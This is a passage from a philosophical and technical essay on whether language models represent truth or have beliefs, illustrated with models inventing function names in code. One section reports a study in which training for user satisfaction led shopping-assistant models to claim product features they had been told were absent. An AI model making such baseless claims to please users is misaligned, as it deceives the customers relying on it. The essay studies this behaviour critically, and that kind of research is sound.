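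A different objection is that Frankfurt's idea of bullshit doesn't suit machines. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* stresses that his project was a moral one. Mácha argues that this matters because a bullshitter understands the standard he ignores and could speak truthfully if he wished. Mácha agrees that models have no concept of truth, but concludes that they therefore can't disregard it, and he calls their errors "a semantic void in which the very notion of truth never enters the process".

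This shows that the bullshit thesis is different from the view that models have no concept of truth. The student with the unread book has the concept and many true beliefs, but they don't determine what he says. Similarly, even if Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right that a chatbot produces its output without regard for truth, the chatbot could still have internal states that differ between true and false statements. Their argument is mainly relevant to whether such states guide the output.

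### Measuring indifference

If a model can have such states and ignore them, one can try to measure how far it does so. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed a Bullshit Index that compares two numbers for each statement. The first, *p*, is what they call the model's internal belief. They ask about the statement in a multiple-choice question and use the probability that the model assigns to the first token of the answer. The second, *y*, is 1 if the model explicitly claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The index is

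BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (m₁ − m₀) / s × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between *p* and *y*, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of *p* for statements the model calls true and false, s is the standard deviation of *p*, and q is the share of statements the model calls true.

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 that four packages, A to D, exist:

| Packages that the model says exist | r | Index | Relation between claims and probabilities |
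|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.99 | 0.01 | The claims follow the probabilities |
| A and D | 0 | 1 | There is no relation |
| C and D | −0.99 | 0.01 | The claims reverse the probabilities, as a liar's would |

An honest mistake doesn't raise the index. If package A doesn't exist, the model in the first row is wrong about it, but its claim still matches the probability it assigns. The index is undefined when a model says that every package exists, because there is then nothing to average for m₀. This would be a problem for generated code, where every import line presupposes that what it imports exists. To apply the index, researchers would have to ask the model whether particular names exist, as well as collect the names it writes.

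Liang and colleagues tested shopping assistants built on two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. The prompt told the model that a product had the feature a customer wanted, told it that the product lacked the feature, or left the matter open. The researchers compared each model before and after post-training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The index rose by 0.285 on its scale from 0 to 1. Llama-3-8b's false or baseless claims that a product had the feature also became far more common:

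| Information in the prompt | Claimed the feature before post-training | Claimed it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| The matter is open | 20.9% | 84.5% |

In one case, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before this training, Llama-2-7b answered that its information did not specify the screen type for two of the three sets. Afterwards, it suggested that those two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had lost their commitment to reporting the truth, more than they had become confused about it.

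The experiment covers only one kind of post-training, and rewarding programs that pass tests might have a different effect. Some of the figures for larger models are also inconsistent. Liang and colleagues list a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini, but their formula gives an index of 0.52 for that correlation. Every index in their table would fit a correlation one tenth as large as the one listed, so a misplaced decimal point probably explains the mismatch.

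The index also treats AI systems as agents with an "effective belief", an assumption that Liang and colleagues state openly and critics of models reject. If Shanahan's 2022 paper is right, *p* is only the probability that a certain token will follow a question, and the index compares one kind of prediction with another. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would have trouble accepting the index as a measure of their thesis, because they attribute a chatbot's indifference to truth to its basic design, which this post-training did not change.

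Liang and colleagues also measured the association between the models' claims and the information in the prompt, a comparison that doesn't depend on *p*. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1, fell from 0.575 before post-training to 0.269 afterwards. Whether or not the models had beliefs, their claims had depended substantially on the information in the prompt, and training them to please customers weakened that dependence.

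## The view that language models represent truth

Developers train a language model to predict text, but we can't tell from this alone what the model comes to represent in order to predict well. Defenders of the main rival view start from this gap in the sceptics' arguments. They think models contain states that represent the world, often correctly. They see an invented function as a local failure, and as weak evidence about the model as a whole.

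### Truth as a means to prediction

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply to Shanahan's 2022 paper and to the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, who had called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together by probability without reference to meaning. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a model outputs likely tokens, but argue that its internal workings could still be sensitive to truth, because telling truth from falsehood may be a good way to find the likely token.

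They draw on decision theory, in which a rational agent combines beliefs, expressed as probabilities, with desires, expressed as values placed on outcomes. Their example is an investor who cares only about profit. Suppose a share will earn her $30 if the company wins a contract and lose her $10 if it doesn't, while a savings account will earn her $5. If she gives the company a 50% chance of winning, the share's expected profit is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = $10, which is more than the account would earn, so she should buy it. At a 20% chance, the expected profit is 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10 = −$2, so she shouldn't. She cares about the contract only because it affects her profit, but she needs an accurate belief about it to make money.

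A text predictor may similarly gain from estimating things the text never states. Suppose a program contains the line `print "hello"`, which is legal in Python 2 but not in Python 3, and later has to read what the user types. The usual function for this is `raw_input` in Python 2 and `input` in Python 3, so a predictor that has worked out the version will be better at predicting the function name. Its estimate of the version can be true or false, even though its only task is to predict tokens.

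This argument shows only that a model could track truth. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". They tested two methods for reading beliefs from a model's activations, and both performed poorly.

### Where the comparison with natural selection fails

Evolution seems to support the argument. Levinstein and Herrmann cite the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that creatures that keep drawing wrong conclusions from experience tend to die before they reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) compares training to natural selection. Natural selection keeps traits that help an organism survive, and training keeps changes to a model's weights that reduce prediction error. The comparison matters for theories on which a state represents whatever it was selected to detect. On these theories, a toad's visual state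 represents small, dark, moving things because toads with that state caught more flies.

Mutations are random, whereas the training algorithm adjusts weights in the direction that lowers the error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes set a standard of success. That seems right, since how a change arises doesn't affect what it is good for.

Natural selection also doesn't always favour true beliefs. A rabbit that takes every rustle for a fox is usually wrong but lives longer than one that waits to make sure. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge such cases, and others in which an organism does better without beliefs at all. Training may likewise put little pressure on a model to learn the functions of a package that its training data rarely mentions.

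The most serious difference is in how errors are punished. A toad that snaps at a pebble goes hungry even if other toads make the same mistake. Training penalizes a model for predicting a nonexistent function only if the document contains something else. Knowing what a library contains helps the model predict the document, but also knowing which mistakes programmers make helps it more. Training might therefore select a state that tracks what programmers write rather than what a library contains.

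For code, the two usually coincide, because programmers tend to run their code before they publish it, and a wrong name makes it crash. So the comparison with evolution fits published packages better than forum questions, where people often post code because it doesn't work.

### Goldstein and Levinstein on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models meet the conditions that several philosophical theories place on mental representation. They argue that models meet all five:

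| Condition | What it requires of an internal state | Evidence they give |
|---|---|---|
| Information | It carries information about something | Probes can read the state of an Othello board from a model's activations |
| Causal power | It affects what the system does | Editing the represented board changes the moves the model predicts |
| Reasoning | It works with other states roughly as beliefs do | A model learned a general method for a kind of addition after first memorizing answers |
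| Structure | Its relations to other states mirror relations in the world | GPT-3 worked out numerical codes for blues from examples of reds |
| Selection | It arose from a process that favoured such states | Training keeps changes that reduce prediction error |

Othello is a board game played with black and white discs on 64 squares. Researchers trained a model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes on its activations identified whether a square held a black disc, a white disc or neither, with an error rate of 1.7%. Because a probe might have learned the rules itself and worked out the board from a record of the moves, the researchers also edited the activations. The model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. The training games left out one of the four possible opening moves, but the model played equally well after it.

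A model can represent a white disc on a certain square, rightly or wrongly, without representing truth in the sense of marking statements as true or false. Similarly, a street map can show a city correctly without having a symbol for "true". Goldstein and Levinstein concede that having beliefs might require a model to tag sentences as true or false and use the tags in deciding what to write, but they consider it unsettled whether models do this.

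### The grounding objection

A model trained only on text has never seen a cat, so it is hard to see how anything inside it could be about cats. Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this grounding objection in 2020 with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages of the two islanders. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not understand what a catapult is, because it has never connected any word to a thing on land.

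Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus, but they give several replies to the objection. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model's states. A state can also represent something that didn't cause it. A barometer reading represents a coming storm because falling air pressure causes both. A capable reader of text could also form hypotheses about what produced it, as scientists do about things too small to see. In one experiment they cite, models trained on the outputs of a hidden process developed internal states that matched the best possible estimates of that process. Many models now also accept images, so an objection based on a lack of perception doesn't apply to them.

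The reply that appeals to images helps little with code, because a picture rarely shows whether a function exists. The causal reply is stronger for code than for statements about cats, because a model may have been trained on a library's source code itself.

They also answer the claim that models are stochastic parrots by arguing that people learn from statistical patterns too, and nobody concludes from this that people don't represent the world. They add that representing physics would help a model predict the text of a physics textbook, and that models can do tasks for which nobody explicitly trained them. These points make representation plausible, but a sceptic could accept them all and still doubt that models represent the world. The argument therefore depends mainly on experiments that find representations and show that changing them changes the output.

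### Why the evidence about action is less decisive

Most theories of belief also require beliefs to guide action. According to interpretationism, which Davidson held, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. According to representationalism, a belief is an internal state that represents something and helps produce behaviour in the right way. Both theories require some stability, but slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer. Goldstein and Levinstein call this potentially the most serious threat to their case.

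They suggest two replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own goals, or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe to achieve it. They also point to coding agents, which plan a task, edit files, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. Beliefs and goals explain this behaviour naturally. But the user sets the agent's goal, the agents they describe start each session with no memory of the last, and training may have produced only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. They leave the question open, though they expect further study of models' internal states to settle it more easily for representationalists.

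### A model trained on robot programs

An early experiment tested whether a model trained only to predict tokens would represent what a program does. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. They allowed five instructions, to move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They then:

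1. generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions, and ran each on five random grids;
2. trained a model on texts that gave the five starting grids, the five final grids and then the program, but never the positions in between;
3. asked it to write programs for 10,000 new sets of grids;
4. trained probes to predict, from its activations after each instruction, the robot's position and direction and whether it faced an obstacle.

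The model had 350 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For the first half of training, only about 10% of its programs produced the right final grids. The model then learned to write more varied programs, and the share of correct ones rose from 25% to 92.4% only in the last quarter. The probes' accuracy rose with that share.

A probe could still succeed by computing the robot's position itself, even if the model had never represented it. The activations might hold only a list of the starting grids and the instructions so far, and a powerful probe could learn to follow those instructions. If so, a new probe should learn equally well to follow them under different rules. Jin and Rinard therefore changed what the instructions meant, computed where the robot would have gone, and trained new probes on the same activations. In one version, they swapped left and right turns. In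 another, they gave all five instructions new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward.

The table gives the probes' average accuracy, in per cent, across the three features:

| Type of probe | Real rules | Left and right swapped | All instructions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, the simplest | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

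Every probe did worse under the altered rules, as expected if the activations represented the robot's real situation. Swapping left and right is the fairer comparison, because the altered path is mostly a mirror image of the real one and should be about as easy to compute from a list. That swap lowered accuracy by only 5.9 points for the simplest probe and 1.7 for the most powerful. However, high accuracy under the swapped rules doesn't show that the model kept only a list, since a probe could convert the robot's real position into its mirror image. The control supports Jin and Rinard's claim that the probes can't account for all of the result, but it doesn't measure how much the model contributed.

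They also claimed that the model represented instructions it had not yet written. The evidence for this is weak. Their best probe reached 77.3% two steps ahead, while assuming that nothing would change reached 75.6%. That assumption did better than the probe one step ahead.

The experiment counts against the view that next-token prediction can teach a model only the surface form of code. But every training program correctly matched its grids, so predicting the text nearly always meant getting the program right, which isn't the case with ordinary documents. Jin and Rinard also restricted the model's output to valid program tokens, so it could not invent a function.

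### What later experiments added

Jin and Rinard did not edit the activations to test whether the model used the information the probes had found. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, ran such a test on another small model. The model was given programs containing chains of assignments such as `k = 2`, `j = k` and `w = j`, mixed with irrelevant lines, and had to give the value of `w`. The researchers also ran the model on a copy of each program with a different starting number, then transferred activations from that run into the run on the original program. When they did this at certain points along the chain, the model answered with the new number, so it was using the information in those activations.

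Partway through training, the model answered 56% of test programs correctly, largely by giving the number on the first or second line. It later built its general method on top of this shortcut, overriding it only when needed, and eventually answered over 99.9% correctly. A correct answer can therefore come from a crude rule even in a model that also has a better method.

Other researchers have applied probes to more realistic code. *CodeRL+* (2025) describes probes for the values that variables take when Python programs run, and *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) describes probes for properties of the programs that coding agents work on. As a control, the researchers in the second study retrained each probe on shuffled labels. This guards against a probe that could learn anything, but as Jin and Rinard point out about random labels, it can't detect a probe that has itself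 learned to interpret a record of the code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), before the model Qwen3-4B had written any tokens, a probe predicted whether it would solve a programming task. The length of the task description couldn't explain the result, but the probe might have succeeded by detecting that a task was hard.

*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) notes that a probe may also read information that the model can't use. It can be hard to judge whether this is the case. For example, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports tests in which a model read a list pairing names with tasks, followed by distracting text, and had to say which task belonged to one name. When gpt-oss-20B answered wrongly, a probe still found the right task 73% of the time.

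Ravulapalli and Chadha show that a model can answer wrongly even when its output scores contain the information needed to answer correctly. Suppose a model always scores "no" at 0, and scores "yes" at −1 when "yes" is correct and −2 when it isn't. It always answers "no" because that has the highest score, but anyone who sees both scores can tell the right answer. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the information was lost on the way to the output. For Pythia-1.4B, they compared a decoder that read the final internal state with one that read only the scores of the possible answers. At the end of training, they found no clear advantage for the internal state on the questions the model had got wrong.

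### How this view explains an invented function

*Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a model that researchers at Harvard, MIT and Cornell trained on taxi journeys in New York. The model planned usable routes, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its internal states contained flyovers and connections that don't exist. When they added closures and diversions, the model produced impossible routes. On the view that models represent truth, a coding model that calls a nonexistent function also has a representation, in this case of the library, that is good enough for common tasks but wrong in places.

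An invented name could then have any of three causes, and each would leave different evidence:

| Cause | What the model's internal state indicates | What one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The function exists | When asked, the model says that it exists |
| Guess | Nothing definite | The model writes different names on different attempts |
| Unused information | The function doesn't exist | Strengthening the state's influence stops the model from writing the name |

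In the Android case, the model would have a false belief if it represented `setStreamType` as a method of AudioAttributes, much as Tom believes that Python strings have a `contains` method. It would be guessing if it represented the need for a method that sets the sound type but not the method's name, and had to write some name anyway.

Critics can object that no output could count against this view if a real name counts as knowledge and an invented one as a false belief, a guess or a lapse. Goldstein and Levinstein are open to this objection because they suggest that negative results may come from representations that are present but extremely complex and sensitive to context, and that unstable answers may be lies. Either suggestion could be true, but without independent evidence each protects the view from refutation.

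The remedy is to identify the internal state first and predict the errors from it. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from Jacqueline Harding, much the same as those that Millière and Buckner describe: information, use and the possibility of error. For function names, researchers could test the conditions in this way:

1. Train a probe on real and invented names from some libraries and test it on others. The invented names should look as familiar as the real ones, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting familiarity.
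2. Alter the state that the probe reads, and check whether the model starts or stops writing the name.
3. Find invented names that the state marks as real, and check whether the model treats them as it treats real functions.

Telling a guess from a false belief would also require a state that tracks degrees of confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann propose looking for one by telling a model that someone draws a ball at random from an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones. A good probe should then give the statement "The ball drawn is purple" a value of 0.4.

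The view would fail for code references if careful probes found no difference between real and invented names, even in heavily documented libraries. It would also be weakened if probes found a difference but altering it never changed which names the model wrote, because the model would then contain information about which functions exist without using it to choose names.

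## The view that it is a matter of degree

On the third view, a concept of truth is a bundle of abilities, and a model can have some of them without the rest. Suppose probes could separate real function names from invented ones in popular libraries but not in obscure ones. Or suppose that altering the internal state the probes read changed a model's answers to questions about a library but not the code it wrote. Either result would make it hard to say whether the model has a concept of truth, but neither would be surprising on this view.

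Anyone who holds this view needs to say what the abilities are and how to measure them. For belief, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes judging an internal state, together with the method used to read it (such as a probe), by four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of the state as "belief-like".

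Researchers look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on it. Economists can measure people's beliefs by paying them for accurate forecasts. In one scheme, someone who says a function exists with probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it does and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. A programmer who privately puts the chance at 0.7 can expect 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = $0.79 if she announces 0.7, but only $0.75 if she announces 0.5 and $0.70 if she announces 1, so she expects to earn the most by reporting her real estimate. A model can't collect the money and may not care about it. But researchers can record and alter its activations far more precisely than they can a person's brain activity.

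### The four criteria

*Accuracy* requires the state to be mostly right about matters on which one would expect the model to have true beliefs. A state meets this requirement if it is high for "Python lists have a method named `append`", low for "Python strings have a method named `contains`", and similarly correct about other well-documented methods. It fails if it is high for true and false statements equally often. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with whether there are chairs in the room rather than with monetary policy. They include accuracy because true beliefs ought to explain some of a model's success, and a state that is wrong as often as it is right can't explain why the model does well.

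High accuracy doesn't establish that a probe detects truth, because researchers can only test accuracy on statements whose truth is settled, and for those statements, truth coincides with other properties. The probe may instead be detecting whether a statement is both true and easy to verify online, or whether scientists accept it.

*Coherence* requires the state to treat related statements consistently. It should have the same value for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". If it is high for a statement, it should be low for the statement's negation, and probes have failed this test. Coherence must also extend to compound statements. A method that reads the model's beliefs about Paris and about Proust must also be able to read its belief about a statement that combines the two. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example,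 nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

A state can be fully coherent and still represent something other than truth. Suppose a state marked every statement about Python by whether it was true of Python 2. It would handle negations and compounds without contradiction but be wrong about much of Python 3.

*Uniformity* requires that the same method of reading the state work across subjects. The state is uniform across cities and plants if one truth direction separates true from false statements about both. If the direction is reversed for plants, so that a high value means "false", the state isn't uniform, even though it carries the information. Uniformity isn't enough either, since a state that tracks whether a sentence is grammatical could work equally well in every subject.

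*Use* requires the model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. It chooses the umbrella. Researchers then push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and the model chooses the newspaper, because it gives at least some protection. A person who had lost only that belief would do the same. The clerk's column of truth marks would fail this criterion because no program reads it.

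An effect on the output shows little by itself. A model may have a state that encodes which language the user is writing in, and changing it would change nearly every word of the answer, but that state has nothing to do with truth. It is also hard to predict how a belief should affect the output, because that depends on the goal. Someone who wants to inform and someone who wants to deceive both do better with true beliefs, but they say opposite things.

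### Testing the criteria inside models

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to language models. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and on the outputs of single attention heads, the components within a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They also steered the models, which means shifting these activations along the direction a probe has found.

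| Criterion | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes for truth | Large models were strongly sensitive to truth |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions | The models' behaviour changed reliably |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probing across datasets | Moderate in all the models |
| Uniformity | Training on varied data | The truth directions were consistent across subjects |

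The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. If a few small components carry the signal, researchers know where to look for it and where to intervene.

The profile fits the view that belief comes in degrees. These models would have failed a yes-or-no test that required full coherence. The large ones would have passed a yes-or-no test based only on accuracy, but that test would not have revealed the gap.

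Whether researchers find uniformity depends on how they obtained the direction. A probe trained only on statements about cities may pick up something peculiar to cities, while training on varied subjects pushes it towards whatever those subjects share. The existence of a shared direction is evidence for uniformity. But Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity mainly so that a probe can detect beliefs about subjects it wasn't trained on. Success with varied data doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on code references, which look quite unlike ordinary sentences.

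Mendozza and Søgaard think the results support the view that models can have propositional attitudes (states such as belief that are directed at a claim), but only on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Someone who rejects that theory can accept every measurement and still deny that the models believe anything.

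### One number behind many answers

Another way to test for beliefs is to check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, without examining its activations. Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist, remarks in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that some people find it almost obvious that models have beliefs, while others see the idea as perhaps a category error. He and the economist Alex Smolin reasoned that if a model has a degree of belief about something, a single number should be enough to predict how it answers many different questions about it.

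Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models in three settings, with 500 cases in each:

- *Kidney disease*: given a patient's age, weight, medical history and similar details, does the patient have chronic kidney disease?
- *Werewolf*: given what one player has seen of this game of hidden roles, is a certain other player secretly a werewolf?
- *Forecasting*: given two versions of a social-science experiment, will the first produce the higher average result?

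The model received 16 prompts for each case. Three asked how likely the answer was to be yes, as a number, in words or as a range. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the model to judge for itself, and the other 12 presented four decisions in three equivalent ways. For example, a model might be told to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, told that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet has an expected gain of 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/5, so all three versions call for the same choice.

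Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case had a hidden value z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They linked it to each yes-or-no decision by the formula

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β greater than 0

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). A higher z can therefore only make "yes" more likely. The number β sets how sharply the decision depends on z, and α and β together set the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. With that point at 0.2, a high and a low β would give these chances of "yes":

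| Degree of belief z | β = 4 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 57% |

After fitting these numbers on some cases, they estimated z for new cases from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured how often the predictions ranked two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. Letting each case have two hidden values instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

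The weaker models also responded differently to equivalent prompts. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow the matching instruction, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best models, asking for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

A harder test was to fit the formula on two settings and two ways of presenting the decision, then predict decisions in the third setting and the third presentation. Predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. This makes it less likely that the formula only captured habits tied to particular wordings.

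The experiment shows that strong models answer coherently, but not where the coherence comes from. The prompts told the models to reason before answering, so a model could have written down an estimate and applied the instructed rule to it in plain text. The method also doesn't require the estimate to be right. A model that was consistently wrong about who the werewolf was could still have based all its answers on a single estimate.

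Smolin and Wilder also asked whether a belief belongs to the model or to a particular run of it. For each of 30 cases in each setting, they had two models produce five different pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This partly supports Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation might be a separate agent, though runs of the same model still tended to agree.

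### Applying the criteria to a function name

The statement "Python strings have a method named `startswith`" is true, and the same statement about `contains` is false. Researchers would have to measure at least four things to say to what degree a model believes each statement.

To test accuracy, researchers would check whether the state is high for `startswith` and low for `contains`, and do the same for a large set of real and invented names from well-documented libraries. In code, unlike most subjects, the truth about an obscure function is as easy to look up as the truth about a famous one, so researchers can include real functions that hardly anyone discusses. If the state is low for all of these obscure functions, it may reflect familiarity, or the model may never have learned about them. This result alone wouldn't show which explanation is right.

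Coherence puts exact limits on the numbers. If the probe gives 0.9 to the claim that `startswith` exists and 0.2 to the claim that `contains` does, it should give 0.1 to "Python strings have no method named `startswith`". It should give "both methods exist" at most 0.2, because two claims can't be more likely to both be true than either is alone, and at least 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.1. Rewording the first claim, as in "`startswith` is a method of Python strings", should leave its value at 0.9.

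To show uniformity, the same probe should also work for packages, parameters and other programming languages, and when the model is writing code instead of reading English. A model's activations might mark the sentence about `contains` as false, yet carry no such mark when the model has written `text.` and must choose a method. Its knowledge would then be available when it answers questions but not when it invents the name.

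To test use, researchers would lower the state for `startswith` and ask for a program that checks how a piece of text begins. If the model merely avoids the word or misspells it, they have only made a token less likely. If it does the job another way, such as by comparing the first few characters, the state is working as a belief would. The effect should also depend on the request. A model that believes there is no `contains` method should normally avoid the name, but it should write it when a teacher asks for a line that fails because the method doesn't exist.

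Smolin and Wilder's approach would add a test of behaviour. Researchers could ask the model for the probability that a function exists, offer it bets on this, and ask it whether to check the documentation first. If checking takes one minute and a wrong name wastes ten, checking is worthwhile whenever the probability that the function exists is below 0.9. Researchers could then see whether the value of z that predicts these answers also predicts whether the model writes the function unprompted. If z predicted the answers but not the code, the model would have a coherent opinion about whether the function exists but would not use that opinion when writing code.

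Herrmann and Levinstein give the criteria no weights and set no threshold, so their account doesn't determine whether a more accurate model or a more coherent one comes closer to having beliefs. This matters little for explaining why a model invented a function, because the cause may be a failure on just one criterion. Inaccuracy calls for better training data, whereas a model that fails on use already has the information.

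### Do the criteria ask too little or too much?

Critics can object that the criteria for belief are too easy to meet. A spreadsheet could compute a patient's risk of kidney disease from a formula and answer all 16 of Smolin and Wilder's questions from the result. One number would predict its answers perfectly, but few people would say that the spreadsheet believed the patient was ill. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

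Uniformity excludes the spreadsheet, which has no entries about werewolves, but not a large database that covers many subjects, has accurate truth marks, works out the marks for compound statements by logic, and checks them before it prints anything. Such a database would do well on all four criteria. One can reply that it therefore has something belief-like, and that this sounds absurd only because "belief" suggests much else, such as a mind that cares about the answer. The reply is reasonable as far as it goes, but anyone who gives it concedes that passing the criteria falls short of what many people mean by believing something.

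The uniformity criterion raises a separate difficulty. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, because a state scattered across the model in different forms would be of little use to researchers. They add that what counts as uniform depends on the available methods of reading activations, but a better probe doesn't change the model. A model that tracks truth in one way for cities and another for code has no single representation of truth, but it still tracks truth. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense.

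Others would also require stability, since a person's beliefs mostly last from one day to the next. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) raise a question of this kind in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* Herrmann and Levinstein leave stability out for now. They see no clear reason to require it while training is still changing a model's weights, but they think it may be reasonable to expect some beliefs to survive new information within a conversation.

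One can object that if belief required perfect coherence, nobody would believe anything, because people aren't perfectly coherent. Smolin and Wilder point out that people also take contradictory actions when someone describes the same choice differently, and state probabilities that break the rules of probability.

More coherence isn't always better in practice, either. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* (2026) compares how models revise their probabilities with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on new evidence. Models followed Bayes' rule almost perfectly when the evidence was presented in some ways, but used a learned rule of thumb when it was presented in others. The rule of thumb often produced better results on later tasks, which indicates that the models' probabilities were inaccurate to begin with, and that applying Bayes' rule correctly to inaccurate probabilities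 can give worse results than departing from it.

Treating the criteria as matters of degree answers this objection, since people can then be coherent enough to have beliefs without being perfectly coherent. But it doesn't settle how much coherence is enough. Comparing models with people would help, and Smolin and Wilder's method allows this because it needs only answers to questions. Researchers could ask doctors or Werewolf players the same 16 questions and see whether one number predicts their decisions as well as it predicts the strongest models' decisions.

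### Which senses of a concept of truth the criteria reach

Accuracy, coherence and uniformity concern truth representation, the second of the four senses of having a concept of truth. They are stricter than that sense, which a state could satisfy by differing systematically between true and false statements about cities alone. The remaining criterion, use, concerns truth-guided output. None of the criteria requires reliable output, because accuracy applies to the internal state and not to what the model writes, so a model trained to deceive might meet all four.

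Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions do not include a grasp of truth as a standard. A state can be accurate, coherent, uniform and in use even if the system has no idea that the state might be mistaken, and Davidson thought belief requires that idea. Herrmann and Levinstein include no separate condition about error because, they argue, any state that represents truth could give a statement the wrong value. But a state can be wrong in a system that has no notion of error, as the frog's fly detector shows.

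A different kind of experiment comes closer. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies how models handle a story in which Anna believes that a cup is blue but it is red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup, and the researchers traced this separation to two mechanisms inside the models. The four criteria don't test whether a model can separate belief from reality in this way.

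However, the story states both colours, so a model can answer correctly by tracking which colour goes with Anna and which with the cup. To grasp truth as a standard, it would also have to apply the distinction between belief and fact to itself, and treat its own answer about a function as a belief that could turn out to be wrong when checked against the library.

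## What learning to predict text can and cannot teach about truth

Basic training doesn't label statements as true or false, but Levinstein and Herrmann argued that a model might learn to separate them anyway because doing so helps it predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a small network that does learn to separate them, and worked out why.

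### True statements near true statements

The Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis is the assumption that, in ordinary text, true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that can classify the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

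To check the assumption, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event by whether it happened. The annotators were certain about 71,274 mentions of events and labelled 2.09% of these false. If the false mentions had been spread at random across the articles, two mentions from the same article would both have been false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

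This supports the hypothesis only indirectly. Such labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened. If an article correctly reports that a strike did not happen, the strike is labeled "false" even though the report is true.

The hypothesis is plausible for code. A forum question about a crashing script may contain several wrong calls, while the published code of a popular library contains few.

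### A language with four-token sentences

Real text has many features that go along with truth, such as a formal style, and a model could learn those instead. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore invented a language without them. Every training example consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. Each subject has exactly one correct attribute, and a program generates the examples as follows:

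1. It sets a hidden variable T to 1 with probability ρ, and otherwise to 0.
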